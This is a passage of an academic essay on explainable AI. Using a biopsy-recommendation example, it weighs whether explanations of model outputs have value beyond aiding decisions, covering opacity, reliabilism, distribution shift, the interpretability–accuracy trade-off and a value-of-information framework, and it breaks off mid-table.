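# Do explanations of AI decisions matter beyond helping people decide?

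## What an explanation is and the ways it can have value

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the field that develops ways to explain what machine-learning models do. A machine-learning model is a program trained on examples rather than written as rules by a programmer, and even its makers often cannot say why it gave a particular output. People who call for explanations usually argue that they help whoever has to act on the output. Computer scientists and philosophers disagree about whether explanations have any value beyond that, partly because they use "explanation" and "value" in different ways.

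*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) describes a physician deciding whether to order a biopsy, an invasive procedure. The physician has patient information such as a chest X-ray, a risk score from a computer vision model, and perhaps an explanation of that score. A biopsy that finds disease scores 1, and a biopsy on a healthy patient scores 0. Doing nothing scores a constant ε between the two, because without a biopsy nobody learns whether the patient had the disease. If the probability of disease is p, a biopsy scores p on average, so the physician should order one when p is greater than ε. If ε is 0.5, for example, the physician should order a biopsy when p is 0.6 but not when it is 0.4.

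The physician here is the decision-maker, the person who acts on the model's output, and wants to know whether to follow the recommendation. The patient is the decision subject, the person the decision is about. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, suggest that decision subjects will ask whether the system is treating them fairly and how they could get a different result. Developers have other concerns, such as whether the system works as intended and whether it complies with equality law. A regulator may also care about legal compliance. A medical researcher might instead want to know what the model has learned about the disease. Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Reasons, Values, Stakeholders*, complains that frameworks for explainable AI tend to leave out policy-makers, ethicists and social scientists, who also have to judge whether an explanation is good enough.

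### Opacity, explanation and understanding

None of these people can find the answer by inspecting the model. Unless a company keeps the code secret, engineers can look up every calculation in a neural network, the kind of model that typically handles medical images. According to Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, they still cannot see why the network gives its outputs, because there are too many operations to survey and because the operations are "sub-symbolic", meaning that a single multiplication deep in the network does not stand for anything a person would recognise, such as the edge of a lung. A model is opaque when people can inspect its calculations but, for these two reasons, cannot see why it gives its outputs. Opacity makes errors hard to foresee. Buijsman's example is Tesla's driving software, which classified the full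 moon as an orange traffic light and slowed cars down on the highway.

An older definition, from the philosopher Paul Humphreys, makes opacity relative to a person and a time. A process is opaque to someone as long as they do not know all of its "epistemically relevant" elements, those that bear on knowledge. The same network can therefore be more opaque to the physician than to its developer, and research can make it less opaque to both. In *Understanding (and) Machine Learning's Black Box Explanation Problems*, Boge discusses a disagreement about which elements are relevant. Juan Durán ties relevance to whatever would justify relying on the results. Extensive testing might supply that justification without anyone looking inside the model, which would leave little to explain. Boge also counts whatever a person needs to understand the model, so even a well-tested model may leave a great deal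 to explain.

*Why and How Should We Explain AI?* (Buijsman, 2023) reports that philosophers fairly widely agree that explanations answer questions of the form "why this rather than that?" Peter Lipton, who wrote an influential book on explanation, once asked his three-year-old son why he had thrown his food on the floor. The boy said he was full. That may explain why he threw the food rather than eating it, but Lipton wanted to know why he threw it rather than leaving it on the plate. Asking "Why a biopsy?" about such a model's output is just as unspecific. It may mean why a biopsy rather than no procedure, why a biopsy rather than another scan in three months, or why a biopsy for this patient rather than for someone with a very similar X-ray.

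Philosophers agree less about what a good answer contains. On James Woodward's account, an explanation lets its reader work out what would have happened if things had been different. It must at least state how the outcome varies with some factor, give that factor's actual value, and correctly describe at least one change in the factor that would have changed the outcome. Suppose the model's score rises with the width of a shadow on the X-ray, and this patient's shadow is 12 millimetres wide. Anyone who knows the width and how the score depends on it can tell whether a 6-millimetre shadow would have led to the opposite recommendation. Philip Kitcher instead emphasizes unification. On his view, Newton's laws explained so much because they covered falling objects and planets with the same few formulas. An explanation of this kind would derive the biopsy model's outputs on thousands of scans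 from a handful of patterns.

Both accounts fit a broad definition, in which an explanation of a model is information about why it gave one output and not another, or why it behaves as it does in general. Understanding, by contrast, is a person's grasp of how things depend on one another, which people show by explaining, predicting new cases and saying what would have happened if things had been different. A physician could have a complete and accurate printout of the network's calculations and understand nothing. Boge also distinguishes understanding why something is so from "objectual" understanding, the grasp of a whole subject such as quantum physics, and notes that some philosophers think a person can have objectual understanding without an explanation.

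### What people explain, and with what methods

People who ask for an explanation of "the AI" may want at least three different things explained. A patient asks about one output. A developer or regulator more often asks about the model's general behaviour, for instance whether it gives higher scores to scans from one hospital's machines. A researcher asks about the disease the model predicts. A correct explanation of the model can be wrong as an explanation of the disease. If the model scores a patient highly because of a mark left by an old scanner, the mark explains the score but has no bearing on whether the patient is ill. An explanation of one output also may not apply to the whole model. Many methods fit a simple model around a single case, and Mittelstadt and colleagues warn that such approximations can mislead outside the small region they describe.

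AI decisions can be explained in several ways. Feature scores are numbers showing how much each part of the input contributed to the output. LIME and SHAP are widely used methods for producing them, and the scores for an image may be shown as a heatmap over it. A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. For example, a bank might tell an applicant that they would have got the loan with an income of £45,000 instead of £30,000. Example-based explanations compare the case with similar ones, such as the closest earlier scan that led to the opposite recommendation. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can give reasons for their answers in ordinary sentences, but those reasons may not be faithful, meaning they may not correctly report what produced the answer. Explanations from the field of mechanistic interpretability describe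 the features and circuits inside a network that led from the input to the output.

Kasirzadeh adds to these explanations based on a system's design, meaning the data developers trained it on, the measure of error that training minimised, and the way they turned a person or an image into numbers. In the biopsy case, a developer's choice to penalise missed tumours more heavily than false alarms might explain a recommendation better than any patch of the X-ray does.

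Since there are several kinds of explanation, we need a way to choose among them. Buchholz (2022), in *A Means-End Account of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a principle of instrumental rationality, which says that someone with an end concerning belief or understanding ought to adopt certain means if and only if they further that end. Someone who wants an explanation must first settle what to explain (the topic) and to whom (the stakeholder). Together these fix the end, which determines the suitable methods, or "instruments". People usually pursue this end for the sake of a further goal, which is their reason for wanting an explanation.

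Buchholz applies this to the rejected loan applicant. A counterfactual explanation suits both the topic, which is how the model's output depends on its input, and the stakeholder, who is the applicant. It also helps the applicant contest the decision. It is poorly suited to helping them get the loan next time, because it describes the bank's model and leaves out cause and effect in the applicant's life. For example, a better-paid job might raise the applicant's income but also reset their years with the same employer, which the model may count as well.

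Boge thinks that naming a topic and a stakeholder doesn't answer the main question of what purpose the stakeholder has in wanting to understand that topic. He calls producing a suitable explanation the proximate aim and contrasts it with an ultimate aim. Conference attendees had to choose between a human surgeon, with a 15% chance that the patient would die, and a robot surgeon, with a 2% chance, when nobody knew how the robot worked. All but one chose the human. Boge argues that if explanations would lead patients to accept the safer surgeon, the ultimate aim of giving them is to save lives, which has nothing to do with explanation. In legal settings the ultimate aim is to locate responsibility, and in science it is to understand the phenomena under study. Buchholz's "goal" already allows for much of this. Boge adds that the ultimate aim depends more on the setting than on the individual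 who asks, and that in science this aim is itself a form of understanding.

### Instrumental, final and constitutive value

An explanation that helps save lives has instrumental value, the value something has because of what it brings about. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002), if a chain of steps leads to some good and the steps have no other value, nothing is lost by taking a shorter route to the same good. An explanation that is valuable only because it prevents needless biopsies is therefore replaceable, since a more accurate model might prevent as many without it.

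Final value is the value something has as an end, whatever it brings about. Writers on AI often call this "intrinsic" value, but Korsgaard argues in *Two distinctions in goodness* (1996, first published in 1983) that philosophers have conflated the contrast between ends and means with the contrast between things that have their value in themselves and things that get it from some other source. Langton (2007) reports Korsgaard's verdict that moral philosophy "has got into a mess" by missing these distinctions.

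Some things are valued for their own sake even though their value depends on more than their internal properties. Korsgaard's example is a gorgeously enamelled frying pan, which people value for its own sake because of its role in their lives. Shelly Kagan's is the pen with which Abraham Lincoln signed the Emancipation Proclamation. Someone can value that pen as an end, with no plan to write with it, yet its value depends on its history, and an identical pen from the same box would not have that value. *A Distinction in Value* (1999) describes the traditional view that there is no real difference here, because to value a thing for its own sake just is to value it for its internal properties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the matter as unsettled.

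The distinction between value in itself and value as an end matters for AI explanations. A heatmap or a paragraph of text probably has no value in itself, but it might be valuable as an end because of a relation, for instance because a hospital gives it to a patient it proposes to operate on. Colaner (2022), in *Is explainable artificial intelligence intrinsically valuable?*, answers yes, arguing that unexplainable systems can be dehumanizing. Whether a system is dehumanizing depends on how it relates to people, so Colaner's claim is easier to defend as one about value as an end than as one about value in itself. The claim must also treat dehumanization as more than a harmful effect that explanations prevent, since otherwise their value would be instrumental.

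Something has constitutive value when it is a necessary part of a valuable whole. James (2022) gives the example of the Saami's reindeer, which are part of the Saami's cultural identity rather than a means to it. A hearing in a criminal trial has instrumental value because it helps the court reach the right verdict, but it may also have constitutive value. If a hearing is part of what a fair trial is, a court that held no hearings would not be holding fair trials, even if its verdicts were just as accurate.

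### Three readings of the question and three test cases

The question of whether explanations have value beyond helping people decide can be read in three ways. The first is whether explanations are useful to someone other than the decision-maker, such as a patient who wants to challenge a recommendation, a developer looking for a fault, or a scientist studying the disease. The second is whether they are useful without a human reader, as when a program uses a description of a network's internal features to detect an error automatically. Both of these concern instrumental value. The third is whether explanations have value apart from every use, and only final or constitutive value would support a yes. Guo and colleagues hold that explanations are valuable insofar as they improve an agent's expected performance on a decision task. Someone who accepts this can still think explanations are worth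 having for developers or automated checks, since these make decisions too.

One explanation can have several of these values at once, which makes them hard to tell apart. The philosopher G. E. Moore proposed finding out what is good by imagining a thing existing "in absolute isolation" and asking whether its existence would still be good. That method suits value in itself, but it would miss the value of Lincoln's pen, because isolating the pen removes the history that gives it value. Three variations on the biopsy case avoid this problem by removing one benefit at a time while keeping the people and institutions in place.

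In the perfect reasoner case, the physician already draws every correct conclusion from the available data. Guo and colleagues define such a reasoner as an agent that knows how often each combination of evidence occurs with disease, uses Bayes' rule to revise its probabilities on new evidence, and takes the action with the highest expected utility. This physician makes no errors of attention or inference for an explanation to correct. The case therefore separates the value explanations have as a remedy for human limits from any other value they have, including their value to the patient, who may not be a perfect reasoner.

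In the equal outcomes case, two hospitals recommend the same biopsies for the same patients, with the same consequences for everyone's health, but only one explains its recommendations. "Outcomes" must cover only the decisions and what follows from them, because the explanation and the patient's knowledge of it differ between the hospitals. Buijsman distinguishes outcome-based reasons for explainability from procedural ones, such as the patient's autonomy. On outcome-based reasons, a procedure is justified if it leads to the right results often enough. Because the outcomes here are equal, only procedural reasons could favour the hospital that explains.

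In the unread explanation case, software writes a true explanation of the recommendation and files it, and nobody ever reads it. The explanation therefore has no psychological effects, meaning changes in a reader's knowledge, trust, feelings or behaviour. Some philosophers would doubt that the file contains an explanation at all. *Toward an Eikonic Conception of Explanation* (2016) describes explaining as an activity that involves representing the thing to be explained. Oleksowicz sets out José Alberto Coffa's opposite view, that whatever produced an event explains it and that explanations of nonhuman facts exist whether or not anyone discovers them. *The Ontic Account of Scientific Explanation* likewise treats communication as "downstream" of what counts as an explanation. If an explanation is information, the file contains one, and its value remains an open question.

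When an explanation goes unread, it matters whether anyone could have read it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a person who lends a house to a struggling artist for a year. The loan may be good because of the opportunity it gives, even if the artist paints nothing. An explanation in a file that the patient could have opened at any time gives a similar opportunity. One in a file that nobody can open does not, so it is a stricter test of whether an unread explanation has value.

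## The argument that accurate prediction is enough

A hospital that has tested its biopsy model on thousands of patients may see no reason to wait until somebody can explain it. On the accuracy-first view, it need not wait. People may use a sufficiently reliable model, even for serious decisions, though nobody can explain its outputs. The philosopher Alex John London gave the best-known defence of this view in 2019, writing about medicine, and Buijsman finds similar reasoning in several later writers. It rests on four premises:

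1. People may rely on a procedure for making decisions if it leads to the right result often enough, compared with the alternatives.
2. Testing a model on cases with known answers shows how often it will be right in use, and testers can do this without knowing why it gives its outputs.
3. The decisions in question have right answers, which people can check without consulting the model.
4. The most accurate model is often one that nobody can explain, so insisting on explanations means accepting more mistakes.

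*Conclusion:* People may use a sufficiently reliable model for serious decisions even if nobody can explain its outputs, and they should prefer it to a less accurate model that they can explain.

Premises 1 to 3 are enough to show that using an unexplained model is permissible. The stronger claim, that a general demand for explanations harms patients by causing extra mistakes, also requires premise 4.

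Premise 1 is the outcome-based standard that Buijsman contrasts with procedural reasons. It has a precedent in political philosophy. John Rawls used the criminal trial as an example of imperfect procedural justice, because no trial procedure always convicts the guilty and frees the innocent. On Buijsman's reading of Rawls, a verdict is justified, even if it is wrong, as long as the court followed a procedure that is right often enough. Buijsman thinks the accuracy-first writers treat AI the same way, although none of them puts it like that.

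### The comparison with medicine

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and researchers are still unsure why lithium steadies mood. Doctors were right to prescribe both because they had evidence that patients got better. *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?* (Ratti and Zuchowski, 2026) describes three features that London finds in both this kind of medical knowledge and machine learning. Both are associationist, linking a drug or an input with a result without tracing the causes in between. Both are also atheoretic, meaning they do not depend on a theory of the disease, and opaque. Medical researchers deal with all three through randomised controlled trials, which assign treatment by chance so that researchers can attribute differences in results to the treatment. London proposes that developers and regulators learn from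 these methods when they evaluate machine learning.

Doctors have also done harm by trusting explanations. Surgeons long preferred to remove as much breast tissue as possible, on the theory that this would keep cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed that the theory was false. London concludes that people should not put explainability before accuracy in fields where they know little about the underlying causes. This argument does not apply to structural engineering, where engineers know enough about loads and materials to explain why a bridge will stand.

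The comparison with drugs supports a somewhat weaker claim than premise 2. A drug trial measures what happens to patients when doctors give them the drug, whereas a model's accuracy score usually comes from stored cases in which nobody acted on its output. Many researchers have called for randomised trials of medical AI, which would close this gap. Ratti and Zuchowski add that the three shared features do not guarantee that the same remedy will work for both drugs and machine learning. Experience has shown that trials manage the risks of poorly understood drugs, but for machine learning the comparison suggests a programme of research whose success is still unknown.

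Statisticians have argued over the same issue since at least 2001, when Leo Breiman published *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*. Members of his "data modeling" culture assume that a fairly simple formula plus random noise produced their data, so they estimate the formula and read its terms as an account of the process. Members of the "algorithmic modeling" culture treat the process as unknown and judge a model by how well it predicts data they held back. Breiman sided with the algorithmic culture. He argued that when a formula predicts badly, conclusions drawn from it describe the formula and may be false of nature. He still wanted to understand the process behind the data, and he thought an accurate model was a more trustworthy source of information about it, even if extracting that information took more work.

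### What counts as reliable

The most developed version of the accuracy-first view is computational reliabilism, which treats test scores as only one sign of reliability. It adapts reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually yields true beliefs. In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) apply it to an imaginary system that calculates chemotherapy doses. They argue that medical staff can justifiably believe a dose is right because it comes from a reliable algorithm, even if they don't know how the algorithm calculated it.

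Durán and Jongsma take four signs of reliability from earlier work on computer simulations:

- *Verification and validation.* Developers compare a system's results with known solutions and with experimental data.
- *Robustness analysis.* Researchers check whether a result reflects the core of the model or only some poor simplification in it.
- *A history of successful and unsuccessful implementations.* Programmers keep techniques that have worked and drop those that have failed. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, gives the example of Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose badly tested software gave patients overdoses.
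- *Expert knowledge.* Specialists judge the system and its results.

A good record is evidence of reliability, but reliability also covers cases that have not come up yet. According to *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026), a computational process is reliable when it usually gives adequate results across the kinds of cases people use it for. Signs of reliability include stress-testing and public criticism over time.

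Durán uses an example to show why a test score is insufficient. In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built a network to sort people into criminals and non-criminals by their faces, using about 1,850 identity photographs, of which about 1,120 showed people without convictions. The network scored 0.954 on a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. To check that it had not just memorised the photographs, they retrained it with randomly assigned labels, and its accuracy fell to 48%. Durán still calls the network unreliable, because whether someone is a criminal depends on laws and social circumstances, and no accepted body of knowledge connects these with the distance between a person's eyes.

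This verdict is sensible, but it weakens the claim that nobody needs to know why a model gives its outputs. Durán could reject the network because everyone knew its only input was faces. When a model takes in hundreds of items from a patient's record, people have to find out what it relies on before they can tell whether that is equally dubious. Durán and Jongsma partly concede this by adding transparency, meaning information about the algorithm's inner workings, to the signs of reliability. They even call it "necessary, although not sufficient", which is hard to reconcile with their claim in the same article that computational reliabilism does not require transparency.

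Reliabilists' main objection to transparency is that it leads to a regress. If a second program displays the features that led the biopsy model to its score, but is itself opaque, a physician has no more reason to trust the display than to trust the score. This objection works against a heatmap that nobody has checked. But reliabilists cannot apply it to every explaining program, because testers could establish that such a program is reliable in the same way as they do for any other. For instance, they could alter the features it picks out and see whether the biopsy model's score changes.

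Critics also questioned the list of signs. Durán and Jongsma (2021) reply in *Response to our reviewers* that the list is open, that they have not ranked its items, and that trust comes in degrees. They are willing to add uncertainty quantification, which estimates how unsure a model is about an output. An open list suits the variety of AI systems, but it gives a hospital no rule for deciding whether a model with excellent scores and little support from experts is reliable enough.

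Even a reliable prediction does not settle what to do. Durán and Jongsma describe an algorithm that detects whether a premature baby is likely to develop sepsis, a life-threatening infection. Some physicians would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never become ill. Both groups accept the prediction and put safety first. In *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough*, Smart, James and colleagues likewise separate the moral justification for using a model from the justification for believing its outputs, although they think complaints about inscrutability may be misplaced. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, find some of Durán and Jongsma's arguments compelling but still see reasons for fear. Premise 1 is therefore easier to defend as a claim about what to believe than about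 what to do. A model's accuracy also differs from that of its users, who may follow it too often or too rarely.

### Three supposed needs for interpretability

Maya Krishnan, another philosopher, defends unexplained models by asking what people want interpretability for. According to Pedeferri's (2021) summary in *Against Interpretability*, Krishnan argues that writers on AI seldom define "interpretable" clearly and usually want interpretability as a means to something else. Krishnan recommends that they pursue those goals directly and stay open to different ways of reaching them. The three goals that matter most here are justifying belief in a model's outputs, detecting discrimination, and reconciling a model's judgement with a person's.

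Krishnan gives the reliabilist answer that a reliable process is enough for justification. She also points out that the causes of an output differ from reasons to believe it. If a colleague explained an answer by describing how their neurons were firing, the description might be true and complete but would not help anyone judge the answer. An account of the pathways inside a neural network may be equally unhelpful. This is a good objection to some explanations, but it has less force against one that names the scanner mark as the cause of a high score, since a physician who learns this has a reason to doubt the score.

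On discrimination, Buijsman reports Krishnan's reply that people can find bias by comparing outcomes across groups, and that developers have techniques for correcting it that do not require an explainable model. A hospital could compare how often the biopsy model misses tumours in women and in men without knowing how the model works. Such comparisons require records of who belongs to which group and who turned out to be ill. They can show that a disparity exists but not what causes it, and the best remedy may depend on the cause.

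A specialist's disagreement with a machine is harder to resolve than one with a colleague. In *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, Hatherley (2025) describes a specialist who recommends one treatment while a neural network recommends another. The specialist could ask a human colleague to defend their recommendation, but cannot question the network. A reliabilist can answer that the specialist should follow whichever recommendation comes from the more reliable source.

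Suppose a physician and a model each judge whether a patient needs a biopsy. The physician is right for 80% of patients, the model is right for 90%, and their mistakes are independent. Since there are only two options, they disagree when exactly one of them is right. The model alone is right in 0.9 × 0.2 = 18% of cases, and the physician alone is right in 0.1 × 0.8 = 8%. So when they disagree, the model is right in 18 cases out of 26, or about 69%. The physician should therefore defer to the model, though with less confidence than its 90% accuracy suggests, and can work this out without an explanation of the model's decision.

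The answer changes if the model is worse for some patients. Suppose it is right only 70% of the time for people with a rare lung condition, while the physician is still right 80% of the time. Only the model is right in 14% of cases, and only the physician in 24%, so the physician should not defer. Hatherley objects to the reliabilist answer on these grounds. People can compare the model's and the physician's reliability across the whole population, within a local community, within a protected group or among patients with one disease. These comparisons may give different results, and there may be no obvious reason to prefer one. An explanation might help by showing which facts about the patient mattered to the output, and so which comparison is relevant.

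### Accuracy on one set of cases and on another

Premise 2 treats success in tests as a guide to success in use. Let x stand for what a model receives about a case, y for the correct answer, and f(x) for the model's output. Let L be 1 when the output is wrong and 0 when it is right. A distribution, P, specifies how common each combination of x and y is. The expected error of the model f on P is the average of L over cases drawn from P:

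Err(f, P) = E[L(f(x), y)], with (x, y) drawn from P.

Err(f, P) is the proportion of cases drawn from the distribution P that the model f gets wrong. Testers estimate it from the cases they have, but the hospital needs to know Err(f, Q), where Q is the distribution of cases the model will be used on after its release. A difference between P and Q is called distribution shift.

Two models can have the same error on P and very different errors on Q. Suppose 300 of 1,000 test patients are ill. The "shadow model" labels a patient ill if the X-ray shows a wide shadow. The "mark model" labels a patient ill if the X-ray has a mark left by an old scanner in the clinic that treats most of the ill patients. The shadow and the mark each appear on the X-rays of 270 ill patients and 70 healthy ones. Each model therefore misses 30 ill patients and labels 70 healthy ones ill, an error of 10%. At a second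 hospital, the same proportion of patients are ill and wide shadows are just as good a sign of illness, but the scanners leave no mark.

| Model | Error on P (first hospital) | Error on Q (second hospital) | Ill patients missed on Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow model | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Mark model | 10% | 30% | 100% |

The mark model takes a shortcut, which Ratti (2026) describes in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* as achieving high accuracy through features that have little to do with what a system is supposed to learn. If the second hospital knew that the model relied on the mark, it could foresee the drop, and decision theory offers a way to calculate the value of that knowledge.

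Defenders of testing have a limited mathematical guarantee. If no combination of x and y is more than k times as common in Q as in P, then Err(f, Q) is at most k × Err(f, P), because each kind of mistake becomes at most k times as common. In the example, ill patients without a mark make up 3% of cases at the first hospital and 30% at the second, so k is at least 10. Ten times an error of 10% is 100%, so the guarantee doesn't rule out any error rate at the second hospital. It is useful only when people have good reason to think that P and Q are alike in whatever affects the model's output.

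P and Q can differ for many reasons. Hatherley mentions a hospital that changes its record-keeping software, a neighbourhood that becomes wealthier, and a celebrity whose diagnosis prompts many more people to see a doctor with the same worry. Ratti and Zuchowski discuss a model that detects COVID-19 from symptoms such as cough, fever and loss of smell. As the virus mutates, those symptoms may become less common among people who have it. Developers can anticipate the problem only if they know that the model uses those symptoms, or can connect what it has learned with what doctors know about the disease.

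In the best-known case, from the 1990s, researchers including Rich Caruana trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die. A neural network was the most accurate. But another system, which learned readable rules from the same data, produced a rule that asthma lowered a patient's risk of death, and the researchers realised that the network had probably learned the same pattern. The pattern arose because doctors had been sending pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved many of them. The researchers decided against using the network on patients and preferred a less accurate model that they could read and correct.

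Here P consisted of patients who had received the usual care, while Q would have consisted of patients whose care depended on the model. A hospital that sent asthmatic patients home because of their low scores would have taken away the treatment that made the scores correct, so using the model would have caused the shift. Defenders of the accuracy-first view reply that the network was right about who would die under usual care, and that its data could not show who would die without treatment. They add that regulators can approve a model only for the task on which developers have tested it. The reply is fair, but in this case the researchers noticed the difference between the two questions because they could read one of their models.

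A model that works in one country can also fail in another. IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, did well in the United States, according to Durán. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its recommendations matched or came close to local clinicians' judgement. This disagreement does not prove that Watson was wrong, since good practice may differ between countries. Durán concludes that an algorithm may be reliable in one setting and not in another.

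Much smaller changes can cause errors too. Hatherley notes that rotating an image, changing its lighting or adding noise can make a model badly misclassify it. A score based on one try at each case therefore doesn't show how consistent a model is. If a model had an independent 97% chance of being right about each of five slightly different versions of the same X-ray, it would get all five right only about 86% of the time.

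### Wider testing and monitoring after release

People who put accuracy first respond to all these failures by calling for wider testing before release and monitoring afterwards. Regulators approve a drug for particular conditions, doses and groups of patients. Ratti and Zuchowski propose a similar record for machine-learning systems, which they call a learning ensemble. It would cover the circumstances in which developers built the system, how they measured its performance, and the uses for which they have evidence. It would also list who is competent to use the system and what equipment it needs. If a model predicted accurately on data from several hospitals and makes of scanner, people would have reason to think it had learned a stable pattern and not one hospital's peculiarities.

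Tests of this kind would have exposed the mark model, provided that at least one of the hospitals had different scanners. Ratti and Zuchowski distinguish a system's reliability in its original setting from its reliability in a new one, and they hold that its record supports relying on it in a new setting if the two settings are similar enough. Similarity is hard to judge. Two hospitals may have patients of the same age with the same illnesses, yet process their images differently in a way that affects the model and that no physician would think to mention. Doctors who prescribe a drug usually know enough physiology to guess which differences between patients might matter, but they have much less basis for such guesses with an opaque model. Testers would know where to look if they knew what the model depends on, and some researchers try to predict failures from a network's internal mechanism.

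Monitoring can catch failures that nobody foresaw, but only after they have begun. It also requires someone to find out the right answer. When a model advises physicians on biopsies, its false alarms are discovered quickly. But if a physician follows its advice not to order a biopsy, months or years may pass before anyone learns that the patient had cancer, and some missed tumours may never be discovered.

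When monitoring reveals a problem, developers usually update the model, but Hatherley points out that updates bring new risks. Adding training data sometimes lowers a model's overall accuracy, and even training on the same data in a different order can produce a substantially different model. After an update, a doctor may enter the same symptoms and medical history and get a different diagnosis, with no guarantee that the newer one is better. Doctors also learn from experience when to trust a system, and an update can make that experience misleading. Hatherley cites research in which the joint accuracy of people and a model fell sharply after an update and recovered only as people adjusted. Developers can retest every new version, but test results for the old version are weaker evidence about the new one than they may appear.

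These problems make the accuracy-first view's standard harder to meet, but they do not refute the view, since each is a reason to test a model more thoroughly before relying on it. Grote's *The Allure of Simplicity* similarly argues that opacity is a problem insofar as it threatens a model's ability to generalise or makes it harder for clinicians and machines to decide well together. If testers could cover every kind of case that a model will encounter, distribution shift would be no reason to demand explanations.

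### When the right answer is unclear

More testing will not help if nobody can say what the right answer is. In *When is Explainable AI Useful?*, Robbins (2025) distinguishes outputs that people can verify from those they cannot. Anyone can check whether a photograph contains a cat, and a biopsy can show whether a mole is cancerous. In a game, the result can show that a move was good even if nobody understood it at the time. In 2016 the program AlphaGo made a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that had an estimated 1 in 10,000 chance of being played. Observers thought it strange or even bad, but later play showed that it was excellent. For outputs like these, Robbins agrees with the accuracy-first writers that explanations have no additional ethical value.

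A hiring system that labels someone a "good candidate" is different, because members of a hiring committee can reasonably disagree about what makes a candidate good, for instance about how much weight to give citation-based measures. Robbins argues that the new employee's later success would not prove the label right, since a poor candidate may happen to do well and the committee may have rejected a better one. If a developer reports that the system is 90% accurate, this usually means that it agrees with earlier decisions or ratings 90% of the time. If earlier committees favoured men, a system that favours men will get a high score. Robbins thinks that people in cases like this need to evaluate the considerations behind the output, because they have no independent way to check it.

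Defenders of the accuracy-first view can reply that employers should predict something measurable, such as whether the person is still in the job two years later. "Accurate" then has a clear meaning, and people can debate the choice of target without looking inside the model. This works better for some decisions than others. Robbins puts loan decisions in the same class as hiring, but a bank can observe whether borrowers repay, though only among the people it lends to. In hiring, choosing a target brings back the original disagreement, because staying in a job for two years is not the same as being good at it, and an employer who selects for it has taken a position on what makes a good employee. Premise 3 is therefore plausible for tumours, partly true of loans, and doubtful for judgements of merit.

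Robbins doubts that current methods can provide the explanations people need. Methods such as LIME and SHAP use one opaque process to describe another. Robbins compares this to hiring an outside committee to guess why the original committee chose a candidate, without speaking to its members. The methods may show that a system relied on someone's address, but they may miss a combination of features that stands in for race and that no human would recognise. On this view, current methods are least able to explain the outputs for which explanations matter most. Robbins advises avoiding black-box models wherever people need to understand the decision.

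### Whether explainable models are less accurate

Following that advice has no downside if a readable model can do the job equally well. Breiman thought that accuracy and simplicity usually conflict in prediction, and premise 4 depends on something like this. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin disputed it in 2019, in *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions*. One of her examples was predicting whether a defendant would be arrested again within two years. A few if-then rules based on age, sex and number of previous offences were about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial system that American courts use and whose formula is secret.

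Rudin also gave a general argument based on Breiman's own observation that many very different models often fit the same data almost equally well. If there are enough of these models, Rudin argued, at least one is likely to be simple enough for people to understand. This makes it reasonable to look for such a model, but doesn't guarantee that one exists for a particular task.

Later studies give Rudin some support. Buijsman cites four, published between 2020 and 2022, that found no clear tendency for more explainable models to be less accurate. Grote and Buchholz argue more generally that many supposed trade-offs in machine learning turn out on closer examination to be avoidable. Their example is a pair of statistical standards of fairness that researchers had thought no model could satisfy together.

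But the type of data matters. Rudin's rules for predicting arrests used a few columns of a table. Savulescu, Babic and Cohen note that simple, understandable models are difficult to build for text and images. The biopsy model works from X-rays. Nobody has a short list of rules that does what a large language model does. Durán and Jongsma suspect that restricting medicine to interpretable algorithms would defeat much of the purpose of using AI there.

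Whatever studies find about the trade-off in general, a hospital deciding which model to buy has to compare the best explainable model for its own task with the best opaque one. If they are equally accurate, premises 1 to 3 permit the opaque model but give no reason to choose it. If the opaque model finds many more tumours, anyone who prefers the explainable one owes patients a justification for the tumours it misses. The difference in accuracy also depends on where testers measure it. An opaque model that is one percentage point more accurate at a single hospital may become less accurate than the explainable one when the scanners change. A ten-point lead across twenty hospitals would be much stronger evidence for the opaque model.

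## What an explanation can add for a perfect and an imperfect reasoner

A hospital that has bought an accurate model still has to decide whether to show doctors an explanation with each prediction. Guo and colleagues (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) treat this as a question about the value of information. They prove that the most common kind of explanation doesn't help an ideal agent who already has the patient's data and the model's prediction, although it may help a fallible doctor.

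### How to measure the value of information

A decision problem has four parts:

- *States* are the ways the world might be. In the biopsy case, the patient is either ill or well.
- *Actions* are the available options, such as ordering a biopsy or not.
- *Utility* is a score for each combination of an action and a state. In the biopsy case, these are 1 for a biopsy that finds disease, 0 for a needless one and ε for doing nothing, with ε set at 0.5 here.
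- A *probability distribution* gives the chance of each state before the agent learns anything about the particular patient.

Whatever the agent observes before acting is a signal. A doctor might have the patient's features (X), such as an X-ray, the model's prediction (Ŷ) and an explanation (Z). The ideal agent reasons like the physician in the perfect reasoner case. Given a signal V, this agent's average score is

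R(V) = Σ_v P(v) × max_a Σ_s P(s | v) u(a, s),

where v is a value of the signal, a is an action, s is a state, P(s | v) is the chance of that state given the signal, and u is the utility. No agent who has only this signal can do better on average. An agent with no signal has to treat every patient alike, and R(∅) is the score of the best single action. The value of information is the difference, R(V) − R(∅).

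Suppose there are 100 patients, and the only relevant feature is whether the X-ray shows a shadow.

| Patients | Number | Ill | Average score with a biopsy | Average score without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a shadow | 50 | 35 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Without a shadow | 50 | 5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| All | 100 | 40 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

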